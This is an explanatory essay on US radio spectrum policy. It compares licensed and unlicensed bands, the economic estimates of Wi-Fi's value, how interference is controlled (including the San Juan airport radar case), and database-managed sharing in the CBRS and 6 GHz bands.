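Some unlicensed bands attracted few products. Apple had asked the FCC for a band in which computers could exchange data without a license. The lawyer Goldberg, who worked on the request, later noted that Apple did not mention the internet in it and showed no confidence in 2.4 GHz for local networks. In 1993 the FCC set aside 40 MHz for unlicensed personal communications services, next to the licensed mobile-phone bands. It later reduced this to 30 MHz in separate pieces, some for voice and some for data.

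Microwave links already used these frequencies, and device makers had to pay to move them. A portable computer could be used anywhere, so nobody could sell one that used these frequencies until the links were gone from the whole country. But manufacturers did not want to pay without knowing when that would happen. Cordless phones eventually filled the voice portion. The FCC approved no devices for part of the data portion, and in 2004 it reassigned that part to other services.

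Skorup counts this band as a costly failure of unlicensed allocation, since the licensed band beside it served millions of subscribers. Benkler blames the narrow pieces of spectrum, the clearing fee and the special sharing rules. The clearing problem supports both views. An exclusive licensee could have cleared existing users from one city and started selling service there, while makers of portable devices had to work together to clear the whole country. The 2.4 GHz band needed no clearing, because new devices had to tolerate interference from microwave ovens.

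In 2007 the FCC opened the 3650–3700 MHz band under cheap, nonexclusive licenses. It designed the rules for small companies selling internet access in rural areas. Manufacturers had few sales over which to spread the cost of new chips, because the band lacked city customers and general-purpose devices. One of the largest planned networks involved two companies that went bankrupt in 2009. Another company, Towerstream, tried the band in cities but had turned to Wi-Fi by 2012. Benkler thought it was too early to call the band a failure, but he saw no innovation there comparable to that in the ISM bands.

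TV white spaces are television channels that no station uses in a given place. Signals at these low frequencies travel far and pass through walls, so Benkler hoped they would let unlicensed devices compete over longer distances. The FCC approved their use in 2008, over objections from users of wireless microphones. No mass market followed. The free channels differed from place to place, devices had to avoid the stations still on the air, and manufacturers could not be sure how many channels would remain. In 2017 the FCC finished an auction that took 84 MHz away from television, 70 MHz of it for exclusive mobile licenses.

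The 5.9 GHz band did worse. In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 MHz there for cars to exchange safety and traffic data, and any system built for that purpose could share it. More than twenty years later, 99.9943 percent of vehicles still had no radio for the band, according to an FCC chairman's statement quoted in *Benefit–cost analysis in the 5.9 GHz band* (Hazlett, 2025). Meanwhile, cars got better navigation and collision warnings from radar, cameras and cellular networks. In 2020 the FCC gave 45 MHz of the band to Wi-Fi and similar uses.

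In most of these cases, the FCC designed a band around a particular use, and that use either never appeared or went elsewhere. One exception was the medical-monitor band it created in 2000, which was popular with hospitals, although it suited Philips and GE, two large manufacturers whose proprietary systems were hard to leave. The overall pattern resembles the problem Coase saw in licensing, that officials cannot know which use will turn out to be best. Unlicensed bands have the same problem if their rules assume a particular use.

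### Putting a dollar value on Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi users pay nothing for spectrum, so no market price shows what it is worth to them. Economists have to infer its worth, for example from how much people value faster internet access or from what the same traffic would have cost over a cellular network.

Benkler cites two early attempts to estimate the economic value of unlicensed spectrum, by Richard Thanki in 2009 and by Paul Milgrom, Jonathan Levin and Assaf Eilat in 2011. Mark Cooper made a broader estimate in 2012 for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. The consultant Raul Katz has produced a series of larger estimates, starting with *Assessment of the Economic Value of Unlicensed Spectrum in the United States* (2014). CableLabs' *WiFiForward Releases New Economic Report on the Value of Wi-Fi* (2018) reports one of them, and NCTA's *New Study Shows Critical Economic Impact of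 Wi-Fi Technologies* gives a more recent forecast by his firm, Telecom Advisory Services.

| Estimate | What it covers | Value per year | Who paid or published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanki, 2009 | Wi-Fi in homes | $4.3–12.6 billion | Microsoft paid |
| Milgrom, Levin and Eilat, 2011 | Wi-Fi, by value of speed or by share of traffic | $12 billion or $25 billion | Google paid |
| Cooper, 2012 | Unlicensed uses generally | Over $50 billion | Consumer Federation of America published |
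| Katz, 2018 | Selected unlicensed uses in 2017 | $525 billion | WifiForward, an industry coalition, published |
| Telecom Advisory Services | Wi-Fi, forecast for 2027 | $2.4 trillion | WifiForward published |

Wi-Fi use grew enormously over these years, but the estimates also measure different things. About $496 billion of the $525 billion estimate for 2017 was economic surplus, the analyst's inferred value of benefits to users and producers. The other $29 billion was a contribution to gross domestic product.

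A simple version of the avoided-cost method shows how sensitive such figures are. Suppose that carriers earned $50 billion a year from mobile data around 2012, the low end of a range that Benkler quotes, and that Wi-Fi carried 40 percent of the traffic of phones and tablets. The carriers then earned their $50 billion by carrying the other 60 percent. The value of the Wi-Fi traffic is

$$V = R \times \frac{w}{1-w} \times k$$

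Here $R$ is the carriers' revenue, $w$ is the share of traffic on Wi-Fi, and $k$ is the cost of carrying one more unit of data over cellular, divided by the average revenue per unit. If $k$ is 1, the value is $50 billion × 0.4/0.6, or about $33 billion a year.

In Benkler's data, Wi-Fi carried 29 percent of the traffic on Android devices and 75 percent on Apple's phones and tablets. An estimate for the whole market therefore depends heavily on which share is applied.

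| Share of traffic on Wi-Fi | Value if k = 1 | Value if k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| 40% | $33 billion | $8 billion |
| 75% | $150 billion | $38 billion |

The highest figure is about thirty times the lowest. A low $k$ makes sense where towers have spare capacity and extra traffic costs little, and a high one makes sense in a crowded city, where the carrier would need new towers. Cooper worked from the number of towers instead, estimating that Wi-Fi had spared carriers from building more than 100,000 cell sites, saving them over $25 billion a year, or roughly $250,000 a site.

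The formula also assumes that people would send just as much data if they had to pay cellular prices. When Wi-Fi carries 90 percent of traffic, the formula gives $450 billion a year. Most people would watch fewer films rather than pay that much, so the method becomes less reliable as Wi-Fi becomes more popular.

### Total value and marginal value

Hazlett's main objection applies even to a perfect estimate of Wi-Fi's total value. Regulators usually have to decide whether Wi-Fi should get another band, and hardly ever whether it should exist, so they need the marginal value, the extra benefit from the additional frequencies. If Wi-Fi already works well, that benefit may be small even though the total is huge.

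He compares the mistake with an old argument by television broadcasters, who cited spending on television sets and programs as proof that their channels were valuable. But viewers could also get programs by cable, satellite or the internet. The channels were worth only what they added to those alternatives, minus their opportunity cost, which is the value of what somebody else could have done with the same frequencies. A study cannot measure either amount without a counterfactual, an account of what people would otherwise have used.

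Hazlett's example is a 2018 RAND Corporation study, which he describes as industry-supported, of moving all 75 MHz at 5.9 GHz to Wi-Fi. RAND's middle estimates of the benefit came to almost $110 billion a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that benefit, if permanent, is worth about $2.2 trillion today. Hazlett estimated that exclusive licenses for the same frequencies would sell for about $4 billion. Adding ten times that amount for the benefit to consumers, a ratio the FCC often uses, gives a total of $44 billion, a fiftieth of the $2.2 trillion.

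Part of the gap came from plain mistakes. RAND treated one-time auction payments as annual and used prices from the 600 MHz band, where signals travel farther and licenses cost more. Hazlett also applied one of RAND's measures to all 1,944 MHz of comparable unlicensed spectrum and got $43 trillion, about the value of all the homes in the United States.

His own benchmark has a weakness, though. Carriers bid for a license based on what they can charge customers. Millions of future router owners might value an unlicensed band more highly, but they cannot easily bid together, so a low license price is weak evidence that unlicensed use would be worth little. Benkler had raised this problem in 2012 against a draft bill that would have made device makers outbid carriers before the FCC could open a new unlicensed band.

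Licenses also have an opportunity cost. Lam, Lenard and colleagues note that exclusive licensed use may prevent unlicensed use, just as government use may prevent commercial use. The surplus estimates for mobile phones are also totals, so they cannot show what one more licensed band would add.

A current dispute over frequencies from 6.425 to 7.125 GHz has the same problems. The FCC opened them to Wi-Fi in 2020, and mobile companies want them. Katz, in a study for WifiForward reported by Wi-Fi NOW, estimated the loss from moving them to mobile use at $2.11 trillion over 2025–2027. *Mobile Evolution in 6 GHz* (2024), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, found that licensed mobile use would bring greater benefits than unlicensed use in the cities it studied. High Tech Forum's *Correcting the FCC’s 6 GHz Blunder* attributes WifiForward's interest to cable companies, which are losing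 internet customers to mobile carriers. In *“Poor” and “cynical”* (2026), the analyst Bubley accuses the mobile lobby of misrepresenting early data on Wi-Fi's use of the band.

Each side's study supports the side that paid for it, which is a reason to check the assumptions before trusting the totals. An earlier study from the mobile side, GSMA Intelligence's *The socioeconomic benefits of the 6 GHz band* (2022), is more useful because it found that the best policy depends largely on how many people will use 5G and fixed broadband, and on how fast the fixed connections are. Better Wi-Fi lets homes with fast fiber use more of its speed, but more spectrum for the router helps much less when the line into the house is slow.

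### The conditions behind the results

The evidence doesn't show that either licensed or unlicensed spectrum brought more innovation overall. Exclusive, flexible licenses worked well for networks that needed wide coverage, heavy investment and one company to manage congestion, while unlicensed spectrum worked well under different conditions.

Devices for unlicensed bands were cheap. Manufacturers could put the same chips into laptops, phones and medical equipment, and sell these products without a carrier's consent. A company could therefore test an unusual idea on a small budget. If the idea failed, the company's investors lost money, but everyone else could still use the band.

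Unlicensed devices had a short range, so people a few streets apart could use the same channel at once, and each new router mostly affected the people nearby. The short range also made unlicensed bands less useful for trucks and trains.

Makers agreed on common standards. Around 2000, supporters of Wi-Fi and of a rival system called HomeRF were fighting over the rules for 2.4 GHz. Hazlett saw the fight as a sign of scarcity, which he expected to cause conflict over the band. Wi-Fi won without an owner of the band having to settle the dispute. It also got faster, going from 2 million bits per second in 1998 to a peak of 1.3 billion in 2012.

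Some of that improvement required new spectrum. The fastest equipment of 2012 used the 5 GHz band, and Skorup quotes Cisco's warning that users who had moved from 900 MHz to 2.4 GHz to escape interference would eventually crowd 5 GHz too. Brattle (2025), a consulting firm, estimated in a report for WifiForward that up to 54 million Americans could face Wi-Fi congestion within five years. WifiForward wants more spectrum, so it has a reason to stress the danger, and its argument relies on the assumption that better devices alone will not keep up with demand.

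Finally, unlicensed devices relied on other networks to carry data over long distances. A router passes its data to a cable or fiber line that somebody paid to build, and a phone that leaves the house switches to a licensed network. Lehr therefore argued in 2004 for having both kinds of spectrum, so that companies could choose the one that suited their product and regulators would not have to guess which would work better.

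## How is interference controlled when nobody holds a license?

In an apartment building, dozens of Wi-Fi routers may share a few channels at 2.4 GHz, and no owner can order the others to stop. The routers still work most of the time because the FCC limits their power and manufacturers need approval before selling them. The routers also spread their signals over many frequencies and listen before transmitting.

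### Power limits and distance

Engineers measure radio power in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. A figure in dBm compares a signal with one milliwatt. A typical router transmits at 20 dBm, which is 100 milliwatts, and a signal of −60 dBm is a millionth of a milliwatt. If nothing stands in the way, a signal loses

$$L = 32.44 + 20\log_{10} d + 20\log_{10} f$$

decibels, where $d$ is the distance in kilometers and $f$ is the frequency in megahertz. For the router at 2,400 MHz, the loss at 100 meters is 32.44 − 20 + 67.6, or about 80 dB, so −60 dBm arrives.

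| Distance from the router | Loss | Signal received |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 60 dB | −40 dBm |
| 100 m | 80 dB | −60 dBm |
| 1 km | 100 dB | −80 dBm |
| 10 km | 120 dB | −100 dBm |

A laptop 10 meters from its own router receives a signal a hundred times stronger than the one from a router 100 meters away, and a million times stronger than the one from a router 10 kilometers away. The laptop's own circuits produce noise of roughly −94 dBm, which would drown out the signal from the farthest router even without the walls and hills that usually weaken it further. Each new router therefore mostly affects the people nearby.

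Without licenses, interference control depends on the power limit. A transmitter a thousand times more powerful than a router would produce as strong a signal at 10 kilometers as the router does at about 300 meters. Krishnamurthy, Murtazashvili and Weiss, in *On the Coexistence of Disparate Spectrum Users*, point out that power limits make rights in spectrum harder to distinguish from rights in real estate. Whoever controls a building largely controls the weak signals inside it.

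### Spreading signals and taking turns

A device can spread its signal by hopping between frequencies. Bluetooth, for example, switches among 79 channels up to 1,600 times a second. If a busy Wi-Fi network blocks 20 of those channels, about three-quarters of the transmissions still get through, and the device can repeat the rest.

The first version of Wi-Fi could instead replace each bit with a fixed pattern of 11 shorter pulses, which takes up a wider band. A receiver that has the pattern can add the pulses back together, while most other signals partly cancel out.

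The FCC's 1985 rules required techniques like these. In 2002 it also allowed other digital signals, but it still limits how much power a device may concentrate in a narrow range. According to the official summary of the FCC's 2014 rules, an access point operating between 5150 and 5250 MHz may transmit one watt in total but only 50 milliwatts in each megahertz. It can use the full watt only if its signal is at least 20 MHz wide.

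Wi-Fi devices also listen before they transmit. Once the channel is clear, a device waits a short random time, so two waiting devices seldom start together. If the device receives no acknowledgment, it treats this as a collision and picks its next delay from a longer range. A crowded network gets slower but usually keeps working.

Listening doesn't prevent every collision, though. Two laptops on opposite sides of a router may both reach it but not detect each other, so their signals collide there. Wi-Fi devices also typically wait for other Wi-Fi signals as weak as −82 dBm, but wait for other kinds of signal only when they are stronger than −62 dBm. By the formula, the signal from a 20 dBm transmitter at 2,400 MHz falls to those levels at about 1.2 kilometers and 125 meters, respectively.

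The manufacturers who wrote the Wi-Fi standard chose to have devices listen before transmitting, which the FCC does not require at 2.4 GHz. CommLawBlog's *Wi-Fi Holds Its Breath as FCC OKs LTE-U* (2017) explains that the FCC does not consider coexistence with other unlicensed devices when it certifies equipment. Checking designs before sale is far easier than inspecting routers in people's homes, but a device can pass a poor test and still cause interference.

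### The devices that missed the weather radar

The clearest example comes from airports, where Terminal Doppler Weather Radars warn pilots of windshear, a sudden change in wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. Between 1964 and 1986, windshear contributed to at least 32 accidents and incidents, in which more than 600 people died. By 2010 these radars protected 45 major airports, using frequencies between 5600 and 5650 MHz.

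Unlicensed devices could use the same frequencies as radar if they had dynamic frequency selection, which detects radar and moves the device to another channel. A device had to check a channel for 60 seconds before using it and keep checking afterward. If it detected a radar, it had to leave the channel and stay away for at least 30 minutes. Government and industry engineers tested prototypes for three years, and the FCC certified the first device in August 2006. By early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was reporting interference.

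That March, engineers from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's spectrum, went to San Juan, Puerto Rico, where interference was blacking out ten wedges of the airport radar's display. Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2010), in *Case Study*, traced one wedge to a cruise ship and the other nine to unlicensed devices on tall buildings and hilltop towers, where local companies used such equipment to sell internet access.

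The radar's signal was easily strong enough to detect. Devices had to respond to anything above −62 or −64 dBm, depending on their power, and in all nine directions the radar was at least 40 dB above the threshold, or ten thousand times as strong. The engineers put one model on a roof, pointed it at the radar and set it to the radar's frequency. The device checked for the required minute, detected nothing and started transmitting. It took three minutes to detect the radar in the first trial and five in the second. When the engineers pointed it the other way, it had still detected nothing after 15 minutes. Yet an apparently identical unit detected the FCC's certification signal immediately every time.

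Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2011) looked for the reason in laboratory tests, reported in the second part of *Case Study*. The certification signal had 18 pulses at a fixed spacing of about 1,430 microseconds, while the radar used 24 different spacings from 518 to 3,066 microseconds. The model from the San Juan roof detected the certification signal in every trial but none of the imitation radar signals. Another certified model missed even the certification signal, apparently because newer software had broken its radar detection. The manufacturer fixed this with an update.

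How people set up the devices also mattered. One manufacturer let users choose how much time a device spent transmitting, and a device that transmitted more had less time to listen for radar.

| Time spent transmitting | Certification signals detected |
|---|---|
| 45% (the FCC's test setting) | 100% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 75% (suggested in the user's manual) | 40% |
| 95% (the highest setting) | 0% |

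A device needed 60 percent to pass, so a certified device would no longer have met the standard once someone followed the manual.

Radar detection could work. The engineers tested seven devices against a real radar in Oklahoma City, and five detected it reliably, although one of them needed software that was not yet on sale. In the final part of the study, Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2012) report that only a minority of devices with radar detection had caused interference.

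Distance gave the radar less protection than it gives a laptop. By the 2012 study's calculations, a device 153 meters above the ground could be in the radar's main beam from 25 kilometers away, and one at 305 meters from 41 kilometers. If a 20 dBm transmitter with a 20 MHz signal is on a tower of such a height, 8 kilometers from the radar, the formula gives a loss of about 125 dB, but the radar's antenna makes up 50 dB of that in the direction it points. About −69 dBm of the arriving signal falls within the 1 MHz that the radar receives. In the study's example, the display starts to degrade at −119 dBm, so the signal is about 100,000 times too strong.

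At first, operators in San Juan retuned their devices by hand. The FCC then adopted an interim rule barring new devices from transmitting at 5600–5650 MHz. Its 2014 order reopened those frequencies and replaced the ban with a requirement for better radar detection. Devices had to check the full width of their signal for radar, instead of 80 percent of it. They also had to pass a new test, in which half of the basic set of signals used the radar's real pulse spacings and the other half used random ones, in case the radar changed.

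The FCC mostly blamed users, saying that the majority of the cases it had investigated involved devices modified to work outside their approved bands or devices with radar detection turned off. It therefore fined some operators and required manufacturers to secure the software. But tampering was not the whole problem. NTIA found that some unmodified devices passed certification and still missed the radar, though it tested too few models to show how common each cause was. The FCC was therefore right to change the test as well as the software rules. It rejected a database of radar locations as too expensive, even though there were few sites and their locations were well known.

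Nobody has fully explained why the original test was so poorly suited to this radar. The blog Marcus Spectrum suggests that the Defense Department probably dominated the government's side of the negotiations, and that the FAA probably assumed, wrongly, that the department would protect weather radars as well as military ones.

### LTE in Wi-Fi's band

In 2015 Wi-Fi companies and mobile carriers began to argue over how unlicensed devices should share frequencies. LTE, the technology of 4G phones, was designed for frequencies that one carrier controls, so its base stations schedule transmissions without first checking whether other devices are using the same frequency. Verizon, Qualcomm and others wanted to use a version called LTE-U at 5 GHz, which would switch on and off in a cycle to leave gaps for Wi-Fi.

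Supporters of Wi-Fi feared that LTE-U would start up in the middle of Wi-Fi transmissions. Wi-Fi devices would also wait whenever they detected LTE-U, but LTE-U would not wait for each Wi-Fi transmission. TelecomTV's *WiFi and LTE will get along fine, apparently* notes that a rival version from the mobile industry's own standards body, License Assisted Access (LAA), did listen before transmitting. According to RCR Wireless News' *Wi-Fi Alliance completes LTE-U/Wi-Fi coexistence plan*, LTE-U's developers had worked outside the established standards bodies and used a proprietary sharing method.

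The FCC had no coexistence rule to apply, so it encouraged the companies to agree on a test. In January 2016 it allowed small trials in Oklahoma City and Raleigh, according to eWeek's *FCC Okays Limited Testing of LTE-U by Qualcomm, Verizon*. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade group behind the Wi-Fi brand, ran the negotiations. Qualcomm and Verizon called the alliance's draft test plan biased, according to Fierce Network's *As promised, Wi-Fi Alliance releases LTE-U coexistence test plan*. The alliance had an interest in protecting Wi-Fi, but New America's *WiFu Statement on Wi-Fi Alliance LTE-U Coexistence Test Plan* (2016) points out that LTE-U's supporters had seats on its board and had asked it to run the process.

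The Alliance published the final plan in September 2016 but admitted that the companies could not agree on every part. The law firm Kelley Drye reported that the FCC certified the first LTE-U equipment, from Ericsson and Nokia, in February 2017, after the equipment passed the industry's test. Carriers later relied mainly on LAA, the version that listens before transmitting.

The settlement was voluntary, but the FCC still had influence because LTE-U equipment needed its approval before sale. In a March 2016 letter, the FCC's chairman told a senator that applicants would have to submit sample devices. The carriers therefore had good reason to satisfy the Wi-Fi companies before applying. Without that incentive, a company could have kept to the power limits and still taken more than its share of a band where all other users waited their turn to transmit.

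### Licensed neighbors interfere too

License holders may still have to fight for their legal protection from interference. Three large American disputes were each between licensed or federally authorized users and a licensee on nearby frequencies.

In the 1990s, Nextel built a mobile-phone network on licensed channels near 800 MHz that were mixed in with police and fire channels. The departments used a few tall towers to cover wide areas, while Nextel used many low ones. Suppose an officer is 10 kilometers from the police tower and 100 meters from a Nextel tower of equal power. By the free-space formula, Nextel's signal is 40 dB, or ten thousand times, stronger. It could overwhelm the officer's radio even on a different channel.

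Both sides were generally following their licenses. In 2004 the FCC decided to separate them by moving users to different parts of the band. Nextel gave up some of its frequencies and paid most of the cost of the moves. In exchange, it got 10 MHz near 1.9 GHz, half of it from the unlicensed data band that had attracted no products. The FCC planned to finish in three years but did not close the program until 2021.

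LightSquared wanted to build a mobile network in a satellite band just below the one used by GPS. In 2011 the FCC gave it permission on the condition that it first resolve the risk of interference to GPS. A GPS signal is extremely weak when it reaches the ground, at around −130 dBm. A 1,500-watt base station, roughly what LightSquared planned, would deliver about −34 dBm one kilometer away, which is billions of times stronger. Tests found that LightSquared's signals overloaded many GPS receivers, some of which picked up signals well outside the GPS band.

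The FCC moved to withdraw the permission in 2012, and LightSquared went bankrupt that year. It returned under the name Ligado, and in 2020 the FCC approved a network with base stations of less than 10 watts and a wider gap between the bands. The Defense Department still objected. A National Academies committee concluded in 2022 that most ordinary GPS receivers would be safe but some high-precision receivers would not. Ligado filed for bankruptcy in 2025 without having built the network.

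The most recent of the three disputes concerned aircraft altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. They work between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz. In 2020 the FCC decided to open 3.7 to 3.98 GHz, part of the C-band, to 5G phones. It considered the 220 MHz gap between the two bands wide enough. Carriers and other bidders offered more than $81 billion for the licenses, according to an FCC announcement that Westling cites. But some older altimeters did little to filter out strong signals from below their band. Those lower frequencies had mostly carried faint satellite transmissions for decades.

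The FAA warned that false altitude readings could endanger landings in poor visibility. AT&T and Verizon delayed their launch, and in January 2022 they agreed to keep some towers near airports switched off. Airlines then installed filters or new altimeters, while the wireless carriers accepted temporary limits near airports. Westling complains that worst-case analysis can block useful services over very unlikely scenarios. That criticism is fair when the worst case is a dropped call, but the risk of a plane crash gives regulators reason to be more careful.

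### What the receivers contributed

In all three disputes, a better receiver would have reduced the problem. Coase's argument that two neighbors jointly cause a conflict fits these cases. The FCC could ask the newcomer to lower its power or the existing user to buy better filters, and the law did not always favor the cheaper solution.

Radio licenses usually specify what their holders may transmit in much more detail than what their receivers must withstand. A company that expects legal protection from interference has less reason to pay for a good filter, especially while the neighboring band is quiet. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment have no such protection. If their receivers fail next to a microwave oven, customers will complain to them, so they have a strong reason to build receivers that tolerate interference.

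In 2023 the FCC adopted a policy statement that asked companies to consider future users of nearby frequencies when designing receivers, but it did not set binding standards. Even with such standards, old receivers would remain a problem, because aircraft and police radios stay in service for many years and are harder to replace than a household router.

### Conditions for sharing without a license

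Unlicensed sharing worked where harm faded with distance. Signals from home routers became too weak to matter within a short distance. Distance gave much less protection to a sensitive radar within sight of transmitters on towers, and it gives little to a satellite that receives signals from a whole continent.

Unlicensed devices also have to do little harm, both individually and together. The satellite company Globalstar feared that millions of outdoor Wi-Fi access points between 5150 and 5250 MHz would raise the noise at its satellites, even though no single one would matter. Globalstar and the cable companies disagreed about how many access points people would install. The FCC capped the power that outdoor access points may send steeply upward at 125 milliwatts, about a thirtieth of what they may send toward the horizon. Any company that plans to install more than 1,000 of them must first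 acknowledge in writing that it will have to fix any harmful interference.

Finally, somebody has to be able to measure the harm and find its source. In San Juan, an internet provider retuned one suspect device by 10 MHz, and the radar interference from that device's direction disappeared within minutes. But the investigation took two weeks and needed help from two other agencies and local companies. Later tests showed that a single device could black out several directions on the radar's display, sometimes not including the direction of the device itself. The FCC acknowledged in 2014 that it could find such devices faster if they transmitted an identifying code, but decided that the benefit did not justify the cost.

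## Can licensed and open users share the same frequencies?

In San Juan, each unlicensed device had to detect the airport's radar by itself, and engineers had to track down the ones that failed. In a newer approach, each device reports its location to a central database, receives a list of the frequencies it may use there, and can later lose that permission. The FCC first tried databases in the TV white spaces, where few devices appeared, and then in two much busier bands.

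These bands lie between exclusive licensing and free use. As Bustamante and colleagues point out, a regulator can set a band aside for some purpose without giving anyone exclusive rights to a particular frequency at a particular place and time. It can still require registration or, as in amateur radio, an exam. They think this makes sense where defining and enforcing exclusive rights would cost more than the rights are worth, as long as something limits crowding.

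### Three ranks of users at 3.5 GHz

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) covers 3550 to 3700 MHz. Navy ships use the lower part for radar. In 2010, NTIA proposed keeping commercial networks so far from the coast that they would not have reached about 60 percent of the US population. The FCC's 2015 rules let these networks operate much closer to the coast by ranking users by priority.

| Rank | Who | How they get in | Whom they must protect |
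|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Mainly military radar, plus some satellite ground stations | They were there first | No lower-ranked user |
| Priority access | Holders of county licenses | Auction | Incumbents |
| General access | Anyone with an approved device | Registration, with no individual license | Incumbents and priority users |

The FCC offers up to seven priority licenses in each county, each for 10 MHz, so at least 80 MHz remains for general users when no incumbent needs it. A priority license protects only the area that its holder's equipment serves. Elsewhere in the county, general users may transmit on the same channel until the licensee builds there, so an idle license doesn't keep others off the frequency.

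### What happens when a radar appears

Suppose a rural internet company puts up a base station near the Virginia coast. A certified installer enters its location, antenna height and direction in a Spectrum Access System, a database that a private company runs with FCC approval. The system works out which channels incumbents and priority licensees need in that area, then grants the base station a channel and a maximum power.

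Even with a grant, the base station must keep contacting the system to be allowed to transmit. Near the coast, each reply permits transmission for only the next few minutes. If the base station loses its internet connection, its permission expires and it must stop, even if it hasn't received an order to do so.

Sensors along the coast monitor the band for radar. The government has divided the coastal waters into protection areas, and when a sensor detects radar in one, it alerts the systems. The systems then have 300 seconds to suspend the base stations that would cause too much interference there or move them to other frequencies. The systems don't need the ship's exact position, which the Navy would not want in a commercial database.

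Each system calculates in advance which base stations would have to leave the channel. It adds up their expected interference, starting with the weakest, until the next station would push the total over the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 units, a hundred inland base stations contribute half a unit each, and two near the shore contribute 60 units each. The inland stations total 50 units, and adding either shore station would bring that to 110, so both shore stations must leave and all the inland ones can stay. The companies that run the systems exchange records every night so that each calculation includes their competitors' base stations.

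Faulhaber and Farber's proposed easement would have needed this kind of cap on total interference. A database that lists every base station makes such a cap possible.

Sensors also restrict use of the band. Base stations near a sensor must keep their signals weak enough for it to detect a radar. If the sensor fails, the systems must assume that a radar is present, so some base stations lose their channels even when there is no radar. In San Juan, by contrast, the radar went undetected and the device kept transmitting.

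### The record since 2020

The FCC's 2020 auction of the priority licenses raised $4.6 billion from 228 bidders, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026*, a summary of an expert panel. That was 22 cents per megahertz per person covered, compared with 73 to 74 cents in the neighboring 3.45 GHz band. Paroma Sanyal of the Brattle Group attributed the gap more to uncertainty about the interference rules and about how priority and general users would affect each other than to sharing itself.

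According to NTIA's *Summary and Acknowledgements*, part of its report on the band, 400,403 base stations had active grants on July 1, 2024, about three times as many as in April 2021. About two-thirds were in rural areas.

The band has since grown much more slowly, though two counts disagree on how much. The Wireless Innovation Forum (2025), an industry group, found 401,257 base stations in March 2025. Fierce Network's *Is CBRS a victim of its own success?* cites the database operator Federated Wireless, which put the number at 450,000 two months later.

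Most users rely on general access, but the usual figure overstates how many do. *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that 96.3 percent of the band's radios used general access in July 2026. Many of those radios probably also used priority channels. In NTIA's 2024 data, 94.9 percent of base stations had a general grant, but only 71.4 percent had only a general grant.

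No public case of interference with the Navy has emerged. Mary Claire York of NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, told the panel that users had shared the band with "no interference instances". Cable companies bought many of the licenses, so she isn't a neutral source, and an absence of complaints is weaker evidence than measurements. NIST's *NASCTN CBRS SEA Task 1 Test Plan Community Briefing* (2024) describes government engineers' plans to take measurements near at least two coastal protection areas, with and without radar activity. Still, the FAA was reporting interference with its weather radars within three years of the first certified device, and CBRS has now run for about twice that long.

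The radar zones haven't kept base stations away from the coast. In 2021, counties affected by the zones used an average of 1.2 fewer channels than other counties, but by 2024 the difference was only 0.12. The affected counties had less than one base station per thousand residents, compared with about two elsewhere, but the radar may explain little of that difference because many of these counties are urban and have good cable and fiber service.

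General users have no protection from one another. Fierce Network reports that outdoor crowding has raised concerns about interference and reduced power, especially in Las Vegas.

### Is the band underused?

Mobile carriers would like more of this spectrum for exclusive licenses. GSMA's *The Evolution of Mid Band Mobile Spectrum in the US* (2026) makes the general case by comparing how much mid-band spectrum countries have assigned to mobile networks. The United States now ranks near the bottom, and the auctions that Congress ordered in 2025 would put it first. Hazlett and three colleagues, whom Westling quotes, reach a similar conclusion about CBRS. They found no sign that sharing had reduced delays, and noted that other countries had put substantially more spectrum to use around 3.5 GHz by relying mainly on exclusive rights.

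At the panel, Tom Power of the firm BigStar argued that most CBRS networks provide ordinary fixed or mobile broadband, which doesn't need a special sharing system. He also said that higher power would cover rural areas with fewer towers. A CBRS base station may use 50 watts for each 10 MHz, including the focusing effect of its antenna. In the C-band, the next band up, the limit outside rural areas is 16,400 watts, about 330 times as much. In free space, a signal 330 times stronger reaches about 18 times as far. Trees, hills and buildings reduce that advantage, but a rural carrier would still need far fewer towers.

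Users reply that the comparison comes too early, since priority licensees have until 2030 to meet their final service requirements. They also point to organizations that could hardly have outbid a national carrier. York's examples included a small Texas school district with its own 5G network and a Marine Corps logistics base of 700,000 square feet. Low power helps these users because it lets a factory and a school across town use the same channel.

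The available data can't settle the argument. NTIA found that 41 percent of counties used all 15 channels, but a few base stations could account for all the channels in a large county. The database operators have better coverage data but haven't published it. Power and Sanyal agreed that analysts need detailed measurements of how much of the band is in use, where and when.

The carriers are probably right that exclusive, high-power licenses would have produced more mobile capacity if the Navy could have moved its radar out of the CBRS band. The military did make room for such licenses at 3.45 GHz, but that doesn't show that moving the Navy's radar would have been quick or cheap. Sharing let commercial users into the band without waiting for the radar to move.

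### Wi-Fi at 6 GHz

In April 2020 the FCC opened 1,200 MHz, from 5.925 to 7.125 GHz, to unlicensed devices. Power companies, police departments, railroads and phone carriers already used this band for tens of thousands of microwave links, each between two fixed antennas. Because the antennas don't move and FCC records list them, a database can protect the links from interference without sensors.

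The FCC allowed low-power routers indoors without coordination. More powerful access points, including outdoor ones, must use automated frequency coordination (AFC). The access point sends its location to an AFC system, which calculates how much power would reach each licensed receiver nearby and returns the permitted frequencies and power levels. The access point must check again every day. If it can't, it may keep transmitting only until the end of the next day.

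The AFC system allows an access point to add interference of up to a quarter of the receiver's own noise. For a link whose signal is a thousand times stronger than the noise, interference at that limit would reduce capacity by about 3 percent under Shannon's formula. Operators of these links worry more about moments when the signal fades and leaves little margin.

The FCC has since added two classes of device. Very-low-power devices, such as headsets, may operate anywhere without coordination. In January 2026, the FCC also approved geofenced variable power devices, which may operate indoors or outdoors at up to 24 dBm in two parts of the band (GAO, 2026). Geofenced access points must determine their own location and avoid prohibited frequencies inside exclusion zones, according to the FCC's official summary (2026). The rule took effect on April 27.

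| Device | Highest total power | Highest power per MHz | What it must do, besides passing a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low power | 25 milliwatts | 0.3 milliwatts | Check that the channel is clear |
| Low-power indoor | 1 watt | 3 milliwatts | Check that the channel is clear, run on mains power, and have a built-in antenna and no weatherproof case |
| Geofenced | 250 milliwatts | 13 milliwatts | Know its location and avoid exclusion zones |
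| Standard power | 4 watts | 200 milliwatts | Report its location and get permission from an AFC system |

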